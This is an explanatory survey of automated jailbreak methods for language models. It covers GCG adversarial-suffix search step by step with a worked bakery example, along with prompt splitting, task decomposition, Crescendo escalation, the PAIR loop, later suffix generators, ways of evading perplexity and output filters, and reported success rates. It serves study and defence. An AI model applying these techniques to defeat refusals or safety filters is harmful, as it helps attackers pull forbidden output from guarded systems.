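# Adversarial suffixes and request splitting as automated jailbreaks of language models

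## Direct requests, adversarial suffixes and split requests

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. People wrote the early ones by hand, usually by setting up a role or scenario in which the forbidden answer seemed appropriate, which took patience and some ingenuity. In 2023 researchers began to publish software that jailbreaks models reliably without human involvement. One automated method adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an algorithm has optimised to prevent a refusal, after the unchanged request. Another, request splitting, breaks the request into pieces that look harmless, either within a single message or across several.

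### Tokens, refusals and filters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ), the probability of token n+1 given the n tokens before it. Multiplying these terms, one for each token of a reply, gives the probability of the whole reply. A refusal and a helpful answer are both possible continuations of the same text, and an attacker wants to shift probability from the refusal to the answer.

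The user of a chatbot controls only part of that text. The operator's software adds a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the user's message and a marker after it that opens the assistant's turn.

A model trained only on internet text will produce much objectionable material on request. Developers therefore train it further, for example on replies that human raters preferred, until it is likely to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to produce harmful replies, and jailbreaks exploit the knowledge that remains.

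Many operators add filters, which are separate models that can block a message or a reply regardless of what the main model does. An input filter checks the incoming message, and an output filter checks the reply. Each can miss something that is obvious when the message and reply are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced both filters in an earlier Anthropic system with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the message and reply together as the main model writes the reply.

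Attackers have different levels of access to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the probability of a given output. An attacker with black-box access sends messages and reads replies, as any customer does. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods by Zhou, Sun and Meng, adds a gray-box category for services that also return partial information such as token probabilities. The best-known way of finding a suffix needs white-box access, though an attacker can find the suffix on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Request splitting needs only black-box access.

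In research, a judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge can be a person, a second language model, or a simple rule that searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes a reply and the original harmful request and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted requests that score 1. It means little unless the reader knows which judge was used and how many tries each request got. The six judges compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) use different definitions of success.

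### A cake recipe in four forms

Suppose a bakery's chatbot has a system prompt that forbids it to give out the recipe for the house lemon cake. Models refuse dangerous requests mostly because of training, not an instruction like this one, but attacks on both kinds of refusal take the same forms.

In a **direct request**, the customer explicitly asks for the recipe, and the bot declines. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a transformation of a base request. On this view, the direct request is the identity transformation, which leaves the base request unchanged, and it is the baseline for the other forms.

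With an **adversarial suffix**, the customer sends the same question, word for word, followed by a string that an algorithm has chosen token by token. The string often looks like garbage to a human reader, and it sits between the question and the marker that opens the bot's turn. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It looks for a string that makes the reply likely to open with an affirmative phrase restating the request, on the expectation that the rest of the answer will follow. A string that does this for many different requests is a universal suffix. Because the question is unchanged, anyone who reads the message can tell that it asks for the recipe, and an input filter can check the same words.

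**Prompt splitting** also uses a single message, but it scatters the words of the question, and the model has to join them before it can answer. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated this by cutting a request at phrase boundaries. The pieces look harmless because "the recipe" and "your lemon cake" don't form a request until something connects them. The full request is still in the message, though, and a successful attack puts the full recipe in the reply. Cunningham and colleagues call these reconstruction attacks. In their tests, the attacks often became detectable after the model had begun to respond, because the fragments came back together in the answer. An attacker can try to avoid detection by also asking for the reply in a disguised form.

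In **task decomposition**, the customer never asks for the recipe. The customer asks in one conversation whether the cake contains nuts or dairy, in another how much longer a larger tin needs in the oven, and in a third why the crumb stays moist for days. A bakery's bot ought to answer all of these. The customer then works out a recipe from the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the procedure for real misuse in an appendix on decomposition attacks. A decomposer model divides the task into subtasks, the attacker puts each one to the target model, and the attacker uses the collected answers to solve the original task. No step requires a trick, since each query is harmless on its own. The procedure assumes that the attacker could not have done the task unaided, because otherwise the attacker would have no reason to use the target.

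Unlike the fragments in prompt splitting, which are harmless because they are incomplete, a subquestion is a complete question that an ordinary person might well ask. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, have their attacking model write self-contained subquestions for this reason. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which presents DecompBench, a benchmark of decomposed tasks for AI agents, sets a checkable condition that no single subtask may contain both the capability and the concrete values that make the whole task harmful. To test it, the researchers gave every subtask from 253 tasks to three guard models (safety classifiers) without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. The tasks averaged six subtasks each.

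| Form | Does the request stay readable? | Does any single message show the intent? | Who puts the parts together? | Does the forbidden answer appear in one reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Yes | Yes | Nobody; there are no parts | Yes, if the bot complies |
| Request plus suffix | Yes, word for word, with a string after it | Yes | Nobody; there are no parts | Yes, if the attack works |
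| Prompt splitting | Only as fragments | Yes, once a reader joins the fragments | The target model | Yes, if the attack works, perhaps in disguise |
| Task decomposition | No; the target never receives it | No | The attacker | No |

A filter has less to detect in each successive row. It can catch a suffix attack by detecting the readable request in the prompt or the recipe in the output, but no filter, however accurate, can find either one in task decomposition.

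Strictly speaking, then, task decomposition is not a jailbreak, because no input gets the bot to do what it should not do. The safeguards work as designed, and the customer still ends up with a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish the two by the attacker's aim. A "security adversary" wants to force a particular forbidden output and either succeeds or fails, while an "inferential adversary" wants knowledge, which can build up gradually over many permitted outputs.

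A second language model can join the parts of a split request, and a fairly weak one may be enough. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes an attacker who sends the difficult but harmless subtasks to a well-guarded frontier model and the easy but malicious ones to a weaker model that will comply. Such combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone.

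### Escalation within one conversation

Multi-turn escalation is easy to confuse with task decomposition because it also uses a series of harmless-looking messages, but in escalation a single conversation gradually moves towards the forbidden reply. The standard example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text it has produced itself. The attacker opens with an abstract question related to the goal, then keeps referring to the model's own answers and asking for a little more each time. In the bakery example, the customer would chat about the history of lemon cakes, ask how the house version differs, ask the bot to expand on its answer, and continue until the bot writes out the recipe.

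With Crescendo, then, the target model itself writes the forbidden answer at the end of a single conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that a model with no history or a short context window resists Crescendo better, because the attack depends on the earlier turns. Task decomposition works just as well when each question is asked in a new session.

There is some experimental evidence that the order of messages matters in escalation too. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared asking a model harmful requests outright, repeating the same requests with minor rewording after each refusal, and escalating to them from safe topics over a conversation of similar length. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B. Repeating the request helped only slightly, so most of the gain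 from escalation came from how the conversation led up to the request.

A second experiment in the survey provides weaker support for the same conclusion. It held the number of turns fixed and varied the order of the preparatory questions. Against Llama-3, attacks with steadily rising severity succeeded 82% of the time, and those in random order 48%. Against Vicuna-7b, the rates were 96% and 24%, but repeating only mild questions also succeeded 96% of the time, so the severity did not have to rise. Against Mistral, both rising severity and random order succeeded 100% of the time.

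Researchers draw the boundary between escalation and decomposition in different places. *SoK* counts decomposition inside one dialogue as a kind of escalation, and has a separate class, "session-splitting", for subtasks sent to isolated sessions. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) labels the two as separate strategies in its training data, with 4,986 conversations of gradual escalation and 2,095 of task decomposition. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) also tests them separately, but its version of decomposition ends with the target model combining its four earlier answers into one output. That puts the forbidden answer back into a single reply, where an output filter might catch it. A success rate for "decomposition" could refer to any of these methods, so before comparing two rates it helps to check whether the target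 model combined the answers.

### The loop behind automated attacks

What makes these attacks automatic is a feedback loop. A generator proposes an input, the target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and the score guides the next proposal. The clearest version is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR uses neither suffixes nor splitting. Its generator is a second language model that rewrites the request in ordinary prose:

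1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. The judge scores the prompt and the answer together as 1 (jailbroken) or 0.
4. If the score is 0, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new candidate.

The attacker model keeps the full history of its failed attempts, while the target receives each candidate prompt without the previous ones. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for up to three rounds each, so each request took at most 90 queries.

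Other systems implement the same components differently. *EasyJailbreak* (2024), a software framework for building these attacks, divides the generator's work among a selector that picks promising candidates, a mutator that alters them, and a constraint that discards those bound to fail. Crescendomation, the automated form of Crescendo, runs its loop inside the conversation and refines its next question based on the quality of the last answer and whether the model refused.

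GCG works without a conversation. Its generator proposes single-token swaps in the suffix, and the score is the probability of the affirmative opening, which the algorithm can compute directly because it has white-box access. A judge decides only afterwards whether the finished suffix worked. Because each score takes little compute, GCG can try many candidates. In the comparison with PAIR, it evaluated 512 candidate strings in each of 500 rounds, about 256,000 per request.

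Task decomposition departs furthest from the loop. In the attack by Glukhov and colleagues, the answers from one round of subquestions are used to write the next, and no single answer counts as a success or a failure. The general formula in Li and colleagues' survey handles this with an extra step that gathers outputs from all the conversations before the judge scores anything. The survey also distinguishes the judge from the monitor, the safety mechanism that the operator can run on live traffic. In a suffix attack, the judge and an output filter evaluate the same reply, whereas in task decomposition the judge scores a text that only the attacker has. The operator's monitor could at best infer that text by linking the separate sessions.

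## How gradient search finds a suffix

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023. Other researchers had already tried automatic search against refusal-trained chatbots, and some had reported that they could not get reliable attacks from it. GCG's components were mostly not new, and Zou and colleagues credit the result to the way they combined three of them: aiming for an agreeable opening to the model's reply, using gradients to choose token swaps, and optimising one suffix against many requests at once. Other suffix generators have followed, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still describes GCG as a standard benchmark for language-model safety.

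### What the search minimises

The attacker first writes down how the reply should begin. For the bakery's bot, that might be "Sure, here is the recipe for the house lemon cake". GCG then searches for the suffix that minimises a loss based on the probability of this target opening:

L = −log p(target opening | system prompt, request, suffix, turn marker)

Here log is the natural logarithm. If the model is certain to produce the opening, p is 1 and the loss is 0. The loss grows as the opening becomes less likely. Only the suffix changes to the right of the bar, and it had 20 tokens in the original experiments.

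Zou and colleagues decided against using a full answer, such as the whole recipe, as the target. An answer can be worded in many ways, and the attacker may pick a wording that the model is unlikely to produce even when it cooperates. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. The attacker would also need to have the recipe already. Targeting only the opening of an answer avoids these problems, provided that the model then goes on to answer, which it mostly did. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried a crude version of this, telling the model to start with "Sure", with limited success.

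The target opening restates the request because a suffix can make "Sure" likely without making the model answer that request. For example, if the suffix amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", the model is very likely to say "Sure" and then tell a joke.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss separately at several positions in the target opening and found that most of the difficulty came from the first token. They then split the search into two stages, first looking for a suffix that produced only that token and then for one that produced the rest. With the same total of 500 rounds, success on held-out requests against Llama-2-chat rose from 19.5% to 39.0%.

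A low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, because a model can agree and then write nothing useful. Losses also aren't comparable between models. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests per model. Llama-2-7B had a lower average loss than Llama-3.1-8B (0.35 against 0.64) but also a lower success rate (58.2% against 64.5%). Their success rate is an average harmfulness score from two judge models. It is a generous measure because it counts the best of the ten lowest-loss suffixes for each request.

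### One round of the search

A forward pass, meaning one run of the model on a text, gives the exact loss for one suffix. Testing every single-token swap this way is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 600,000 possible swaps, more than twice the number of forward passes in a full GCG search.

GCG uses gradients to guess which token swaps are worth testing. A gradient describes small, smooth changes, but there is nothing halfway between the tokens "cake" and "bread". The model's first layer, however, turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. Zou and colleagues remark that attacking a model by adjusting embeddings directly is relatively trivial, but the resulting embeddings usually match no real tokens, and chatbot users can only type text.

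The workaround comes from *HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling text classifiers by swapping single characters. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other item in the vocabulary. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding in the table. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. One backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients in training, can therefore estimate, for every vocabulary token at every suffix position, how much the loss would change if that token were placed there. Without these estimates, every possible swap would need a separate forward pass (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

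A round of GCG then goes as follows, with the settings from 2023:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 suffix positions.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative values, which are the ones that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the 5,120 on the shortlists. Each swap changes one token at one position and leaves the other 19 alone.
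4. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes to get their exact losses.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The search stops after 500 rounds. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is "greedy" because step 5 takes the best swap for the current round without considering later rounds. A "coordinate" is a single suffix position. The published pseudocode compares the 512 candidates only with one another, not with the current suffix, so the loss can rise if every candidate is worse than the current suffix. GCG also keeps no record of the suffixes it has tested, and in a small check by Li and colleagues, about 6% of its tests were repeats.

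The search can run on a single consumer graphics card. On an RTX 3090, Li and colleagues measured 49 minutes for a run against Llama-2-7B with 512 swaps per round. Cutting the batch to 64 swaps reduced the time to 7 minutes and the success rate from 65.5% to 58.2%.

### A two-token suffix worked by hand

Suppose the bakery's customer has a two-token suffix, "maple clock", and a three-token target opening, "Sure", "here" and "is". All the numbers in this example are invented. With the current suffix, the bot gives the three opening tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The whole opening has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02.

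The search uses the gradient to shortlist two tokens for each position: "river" and "seven" to replace "maple", and "velvet" and "north" to replace "clock". It then picks three of these four possible swaps at random for exact testing.

| Swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | Probabilities of "Sure", "here", "is" | Product | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maple" to "river" | 0.42 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.288 | 1.24 |
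| "maple" to "seven" | 0.82 | 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.396 | 0.93 |
| "clock" to "velvet" | 0.72 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.62 |

The gradient ranked "river" first, but that swap makes the opening less likely than before. "Velvet" has the lowest exact loss, so the suffix becomes "maple velvet", and the next round computes new gradients for that suffix. After this swap, each token of the opening has a probability above one half at its step, so a bot that always picks the most probable token will begin its reply with "Sure here is". The loss doesn't measure whether the bot then gives the recipe.

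### Why the gradient only makes the shortlist

HotFlip made whichever swap the gradient ranked highest, so in the example it would have chosen "river". The ranking can be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny step towards another token, whereas a swap goes the whole way. The predicted change in loss is g · (e_new − e_old), where g is the gradient at that position and e_new and e_old are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. This is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, and it tends to get worse as the two embeddings get further apart.

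Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the ranking by running GCG with a one-token suffix. At ten points during the run, they compared the predicted order of the 64 shortlisted tokens with their order by actual loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Penalising tokens with distant embeddings raised it to 0.285.

The comparison covers only tokens that had already been shortlisted by gradient, so the shortlist may still be better than a random list. Cardoso and colleagues found some evidence that it is, in a different task where they used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. When they drew swaps from the entire vocabulary, helpful ones were more common among tokens with favourable gradients. Among shortlisted tokens, rank hardly predicted whether a swap would help, although the largest gains came disproportionately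 from the top ranks. They also found many good swaps whose benefit the gradient underestimated.

If jailbreaking is similar, GCG can work with a poor estimate because the shortlist has to contain only a few very good tokens, which the exact evaluation then identifies. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this. Its version of GCG skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations, but still uses the true loss to choose each swap.

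### AutoPrompt, the predecessor

GCG took the combination of a gradient shortlist and exact testing from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to study what models such as BERT and RoBERTa had learned before task-specific training, rather than to jailbreak them. *AutoPrompt* turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. Because the answers depend heavily on the wording, it automatically added a few "trigger" tokens, the same ones for every input, and optimised them to make the right answers more likely. With these triggers, RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a handwritten prompt. The optimised triggers looked like random words, much as GCG's suffixes do.

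GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in testing swaps at all positions in each round, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position at the start of the round and tests replacements only there. In the toy example, an AutoPrompt round that had chosen the first position would have picked "seven", ended with a loss of 0.93, and been unable to find "velvet". A round spent on a position that already holds a good token is mostly wasted, and GCG avoids this by comparing swaps across positions.

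Zou and colleagues described the change as seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it mattered. They gave both methods 512 forward passes per round, so the comparison is fair on compute.

### One suffix for many requests

If a suffix works only for the lemon cake recipe, every other recipe needs a new search. To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening, and looks for swaps that lower the total.

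Suppose the customer also wants the scone recipe, and the loss for that request is 0.90 with the suffix "maple clock", which makes the total 1.92. Changing "clock" to "velvet" still lowers the cake loss to 0.62, but if it raises the scone loss to 1.50, the total rises to 2.12. If changing "maple" to "seven" gives 0.93 for the cake and 0.70 for the scones, the total falls to 1.63, and GCG makes that swap even though it lowers the cake loss less.

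GCG also sums the requests' gradients when it makes the shortlist. It first clips each gradient to a standard length so that a request with an unusually steep one can't dominate the sum. Zou and colleagues started with a single request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for every request from the start.

The sum can also run over several models, in the hope that a suffix that works on a few open models will also work on a closed one. Adding gradients across models is simple when the models share a tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, because each entry in the gradient then refers to the same token in every model. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, two sizes of an open chatbot, and for one suffix they also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot.

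### Results on open models in 2023

To test the attack, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a benchmark that the *Faster-GCG* experiments still use. It contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and misinformation, averaging 16 tokens each, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. The researchers generated the entries by giving examples to a language model without safety training.

In the string test, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs exactly the target text. The optimised tokens make up the entire user message, with no request before them, so this test measures control over the model's output and doesn't involve a suffix. In the behaviour test, the suffix follows a request, and the attack succeeds if the reply makes a reasonable attempt to comply. A human judges this where necessary.

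| Test | AutoPrompt on Vicuna-7B | GCG on Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string (100 strings) | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Separate suffix for each of 100 behaviours | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Universal suffix, on the 25 behaviours used to optimise it | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same universal suffix, on 100 new behaviours | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

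The most quoted of these figures, 99 out of 100 behaviours on Vicuna, is weak evidence that GCG was an advance. AutoPrompt managed 95 on the same model, which suggests that Vicuna was easy to jailbreak. GCG's advantage appears in the harder tests, on exact strings and on Llama-2. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, which use smooth approximations to the tokens, produced no exact strings on either model and never exceeded 11% on behaviours.

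In the Llama-2 column, the separate suffixes succeeded on 56% of behaviours, while the universal suffix succeeded on 84% of behaviours not used to create it. This is surprising because a suffix made for a particular request would be expected to do at least as well as a shared one. Chance may partly explain the difference. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG runs from the same starting text often ended in very different places, because a greedy search can get stuck. Each separate suffix came from a single run that might have got stuck, and the universal figure comes from a single run that may have gone well.

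### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes, each on 25 behaviours. They used the Vicuna models for two of them, with different random seeds, and Vicuna and Guanaco together for the third. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other behaviours against commercial models whose weights they didn't have.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
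|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best single short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The introduction to the paper gives success rates of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The last two come from the bottom row of the table, where an attack counts as successful if any of four suffixes (three short ones and a long one made by joining them) works on the request. The 84% doesn't match anything in the table, or the 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 that the paper gives elsewhere. It is far too high for GPT-4, where even trying all four suffixes succeeded on fewer than half of the behaviours.

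PaLM-2 had a further disadvantage. Its replies varied between attempts, so the researchers collected eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. With four suffixes, a request could get up to 32 chances. A real attacker can keep trying, so the bottom row is a fair estimate of what a patient one could have achieved. The row above better measures how well one universal suffix transfers, although it also uses the best suffix for each model, chosen after the fact.

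More optimisation did not always help. The joined-up suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but its success rate on GPT-4 was only 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the message and replied with a request for clarification. In the run with four source models, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined while the loss on the source models levelled off, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialised to those models.

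The low figure for Claude 2 may partly reflect a content filter that appeared to screen messages in the chat interface before they reached the model. For the Claude 2 jailbreak they illustrate, Zou and colleagues also had to engage the bot first in a word game that substituted other words for key terms in the request. They warned against reading the table as evidence that newer models were more robust, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so might share its weaknesses.

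### GCG on newer models

All the models in the 2023 tests are obsolete. Zou and colleagues also shared their results with the companies before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working.

Li and colleagues have since extended *Faster-GCG* to newer models and, for comparison, ran the original GCG with 64 swaps per round. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model released in February 2026, GCG had a success rate of 77.9%. The rate fell to 30.5% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, even though the attack's target opening accounted for the reasoning step. White-box access to a small model thus still puts an attacker in a strong position, at least when the model answers immediately.

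Transfer was much weaker. Suffixes optimised on Qwen3.5 scored 16.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, 4.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.0% on GPT-5-mini. Those suffixes came from a single small model, so a different source model might have done better, though Li and colleagues note that finding a suitable one remains difficult.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rate fell as open models got larger, and attributes this to a more complicated loss function that is harder to search. The paper also found that judging a reply by its opening words greatly overstated success compared with having GPT-4o assess its meaning. This error is especially likely with GCG, because it optimises for those opening words.

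## Other automated ways of producing suffixes

GCG changes one token at a time, always keeps the best candidate, and normally starts from scratch for each new request. Researchers have since changed nearly all of these choices. Some keep the gradient but use it differently in the search, some drop it, and some train a language model to write suffixes directly. Others accept a weaker attack to get suffixes that read like ordinary sentences, because a filter can easily detect GCG's gibberish.

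### Changing how the search runs

DeGCG, a two-stage method introduced by Liu and colleagues, changes the starting point of the search for a suffix. Its first stage aims only to make the model open with a word such as "Sure", whatever the request, so they expected the resulting suffix to be a useful starting point on other models too. In one test, they ran the first stage on Mistral (the source model) and the second on Llama-2-chat (the target), and the attack succeeded on 28.9% of held-out requests. Plain GCG succeeded on 19.5% with the same total number of rounds. DeGCG helped little where GCG already worked well. Against Mistral, which GCG jailbroke 84.4% of the time, starting from three of the four source models gave slightly lower success rates than GCG. All the models were open models with about 7 billion parameters, and the attacker needs gradients from both source and target.

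A variant that alternates between the two stages handles long suffixes better. Extra tokens allow more combinations but make the search harder. On OpenChat, lengthening the suffix from 20 to 100 tokens cut GCG's success rate from 69.4% to 56.0%, while the alternating variant's rose from 79.2% to 90.6%.

T-GCG, from *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, changes how the search picks a winner. To avoid getting stuck, as GCG can, it borrows a remedy from simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse step in the hope of finding a better route later. It draws the next suffix at random, giving each candidate a probability proportional to

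exp(−Δ / T)

where Δ is the gap between that candidate's loss and the lowest loss in the round, and T is a "temperature" that sets how much randomness to allow. In the bakery example, the three candidates had losses of 0.62 ("velvet"), 0.93 ("seven") and 1.24 ("river"). At a temperature of 0.31, the search picks "velvet" 67% of the time, "seven" 24% and "river" 9%. At 0.1 it picks "velvet" over 95% of the time and is nearly greedy again. T-GCG uses a similar lottery to build the shortlist of tokens.

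There is little evidence that T-GCG improves on GCG. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, T-GCG scored 73.6% and GCG 68.7% when responses were checked only for refusal phrases. When GPT-4o judged the content, T-GCG scored 37.8% and GCG 39.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A T-GCG setting with more randomness scored lower under both methods of judging.

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suffix needs all its tokens. The method gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by that weight. An extra term in the loss rises with the average weight, so the optimisation lowers the weights of tokens that contribute little. The method then deletes the tokens with the lowest weights, and restores them if the loss goes up.

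Pruning removed an average of 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, or about two tokens, though in one case it removed 12. Most tokens in a GCG suffix therefore seem to have some effect. The average success rate for 30-token suffixes was 78% with pruning and 81% without, a difference within the margin of error for 50 requests. Runs took about 17% less time on average, but most of the saving came from Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna, pruning a 30-token suffix saved less than one second out of 117.

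*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI coding agents design attack algorithms, tested 33 published methods with the same amount of compute. Each method had to make five open models output sequences of ten random tokens. GCG finished with an average loss of 4.43, lower than DeGCG (5.33), Mask-GCG (5.62) and T-GCG (9.95), although each of these methods looks good in its own paper.

The test puts methods designed for jailbreaking at a disadvantage. DeGCG's first stage makes sense when the opening word determines whether the model refuses, but a random sequence has no such word. The researchers also had to switch off Mask-GCG's pruning to keep suffix lengths equal. Mask-GCG's poor average comes almost entirely from one model, Gemma-7B. Still, the results give little reason to think that any of the three is a better general-purpose optimiser than GCG.

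### Searching without gradients

Random search makes a random change to the suffix and keeps it if the target opening becomes more likely. It needs no gradients, but it does need the probability of at least the first token of the reply, so it is a gray-box attack.

The drawback of random search is that most random changes are useless. In the *Claudini* comparison, two random-search methods, PRS and RAILS, had average losses of 12.33 and 13.01, roughly three times GCG's. This was despite a compute count that favoured them, since it included only forward passes for methods without a backward pass.

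The original PRS attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combines random changes to the suffix with three other features: a handwritten template that tells the model not to refuse, a starting suffix prepared for the particular model, and the goal of raising the probability of only one opening token. *Claudini* removed all three. Its result shows that random search is a poor way to force ten arbitrary tokens, but not how well the complete attack works. It also suggests that when the complete attack succeeds, the template and prepared suffix may be much of the reason.

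### Training a model to write suffixes

GCG tests thousands of suffixes for each request and discards all but one. As *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) explains, many of the discarded suffixes would have worked, even when their loss was relatively high. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) used these suffixes as training data. They ran GCG on a set of requests, tried every candidate on the target model, scored the replies for harmfulness with a separate model, and kept the suffixes that had produced harmful replies. They then trained a language model on pairs of requests and successful suffixes, with 200 suffixes for each request. Given a new request, the trained model quickly generates many suffixes, which are still gibberish.

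Mu and colleagues measured success rates of 93% to 100% for AmpleGCG on two Llama-2 models and Vicuna-7B, compared with 58% to 100% for GCG. But AmpleGCG had 100 candidates to draw on, and the judge only checked for refusal phrases.

AdvPrompter, by Paulus and colleagues, also trains a generator, but doesn't need an existing set of GCG suffixes. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes its training as two alternating steps. The first searches for a good suffix for each training request, using the same kind of loss as GCG. The second trains the generator to write those suffixes given those requests. As the steps repeat, the generator learns to fit its suffix to the request. The training also penalises unnatural wording, so the suffixes are fairly readable.

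A generator has to be trained before it can produce suffixes. Beetham and colleagues put AdvPrompter's training at about 22 hours and a GCG run at 16 minutes per request, so the training takes as long as running GCG on roughly 80 requests. GCG would therefore suit an attacker with a single request, while a safety team testing a model on thousands would prefer the generator, provided that its weaker suffixes still jailbreak the model.

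### Why readability matters

A simple filter can catch GCG suffixes without understanding them, by measuring perplexity. The perplexity of a text is

exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p over its n tokens)

where p is the probability that a language model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After a question about a lemon cake, "maple velvet" is very improbable and "and list the ingredients" is not. A filter that blocks only very high perplexity will stop the first and pass the second.

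Beetham and colleagues compared four methods on requests from AdvBench. AutoDAN runs a separate search for each request, as GCG does, but penalises unnatural wording.

| Attack | Suffix perplexity (Vicuna-7B as target) | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B | Time for 1 suffix | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92,471 | 99.1% in 1 try | 23.7% in 1 try | 16 minutes | 25 hours |
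| AutoDAN | 83 | 92.7% in 1 try | 20.9% in 1 try | 15 minutes | 23 hours |
| AdvPrompter | 12 | 26.9% in 1 try, 99.0% in 100 | 1.0% in 1 try, 7.7% in 10 | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| LIAR | 2 | 12.6% in 1 try, 97.1% in 100 | 0.7% in 1 try, 3.9% in 100 | 37 seconds | 45 seconds |

Perplexities from different papers aren't comparable. Mu and colleagues scored the text with GPT-2 and found a median perplexity of about 4,600 for GCG suffixes and 3,500 for pruned ones. The pruned suffixes are still very far from ordinary prose, although Mu and colleagues present the drop as an improvement in stealth.

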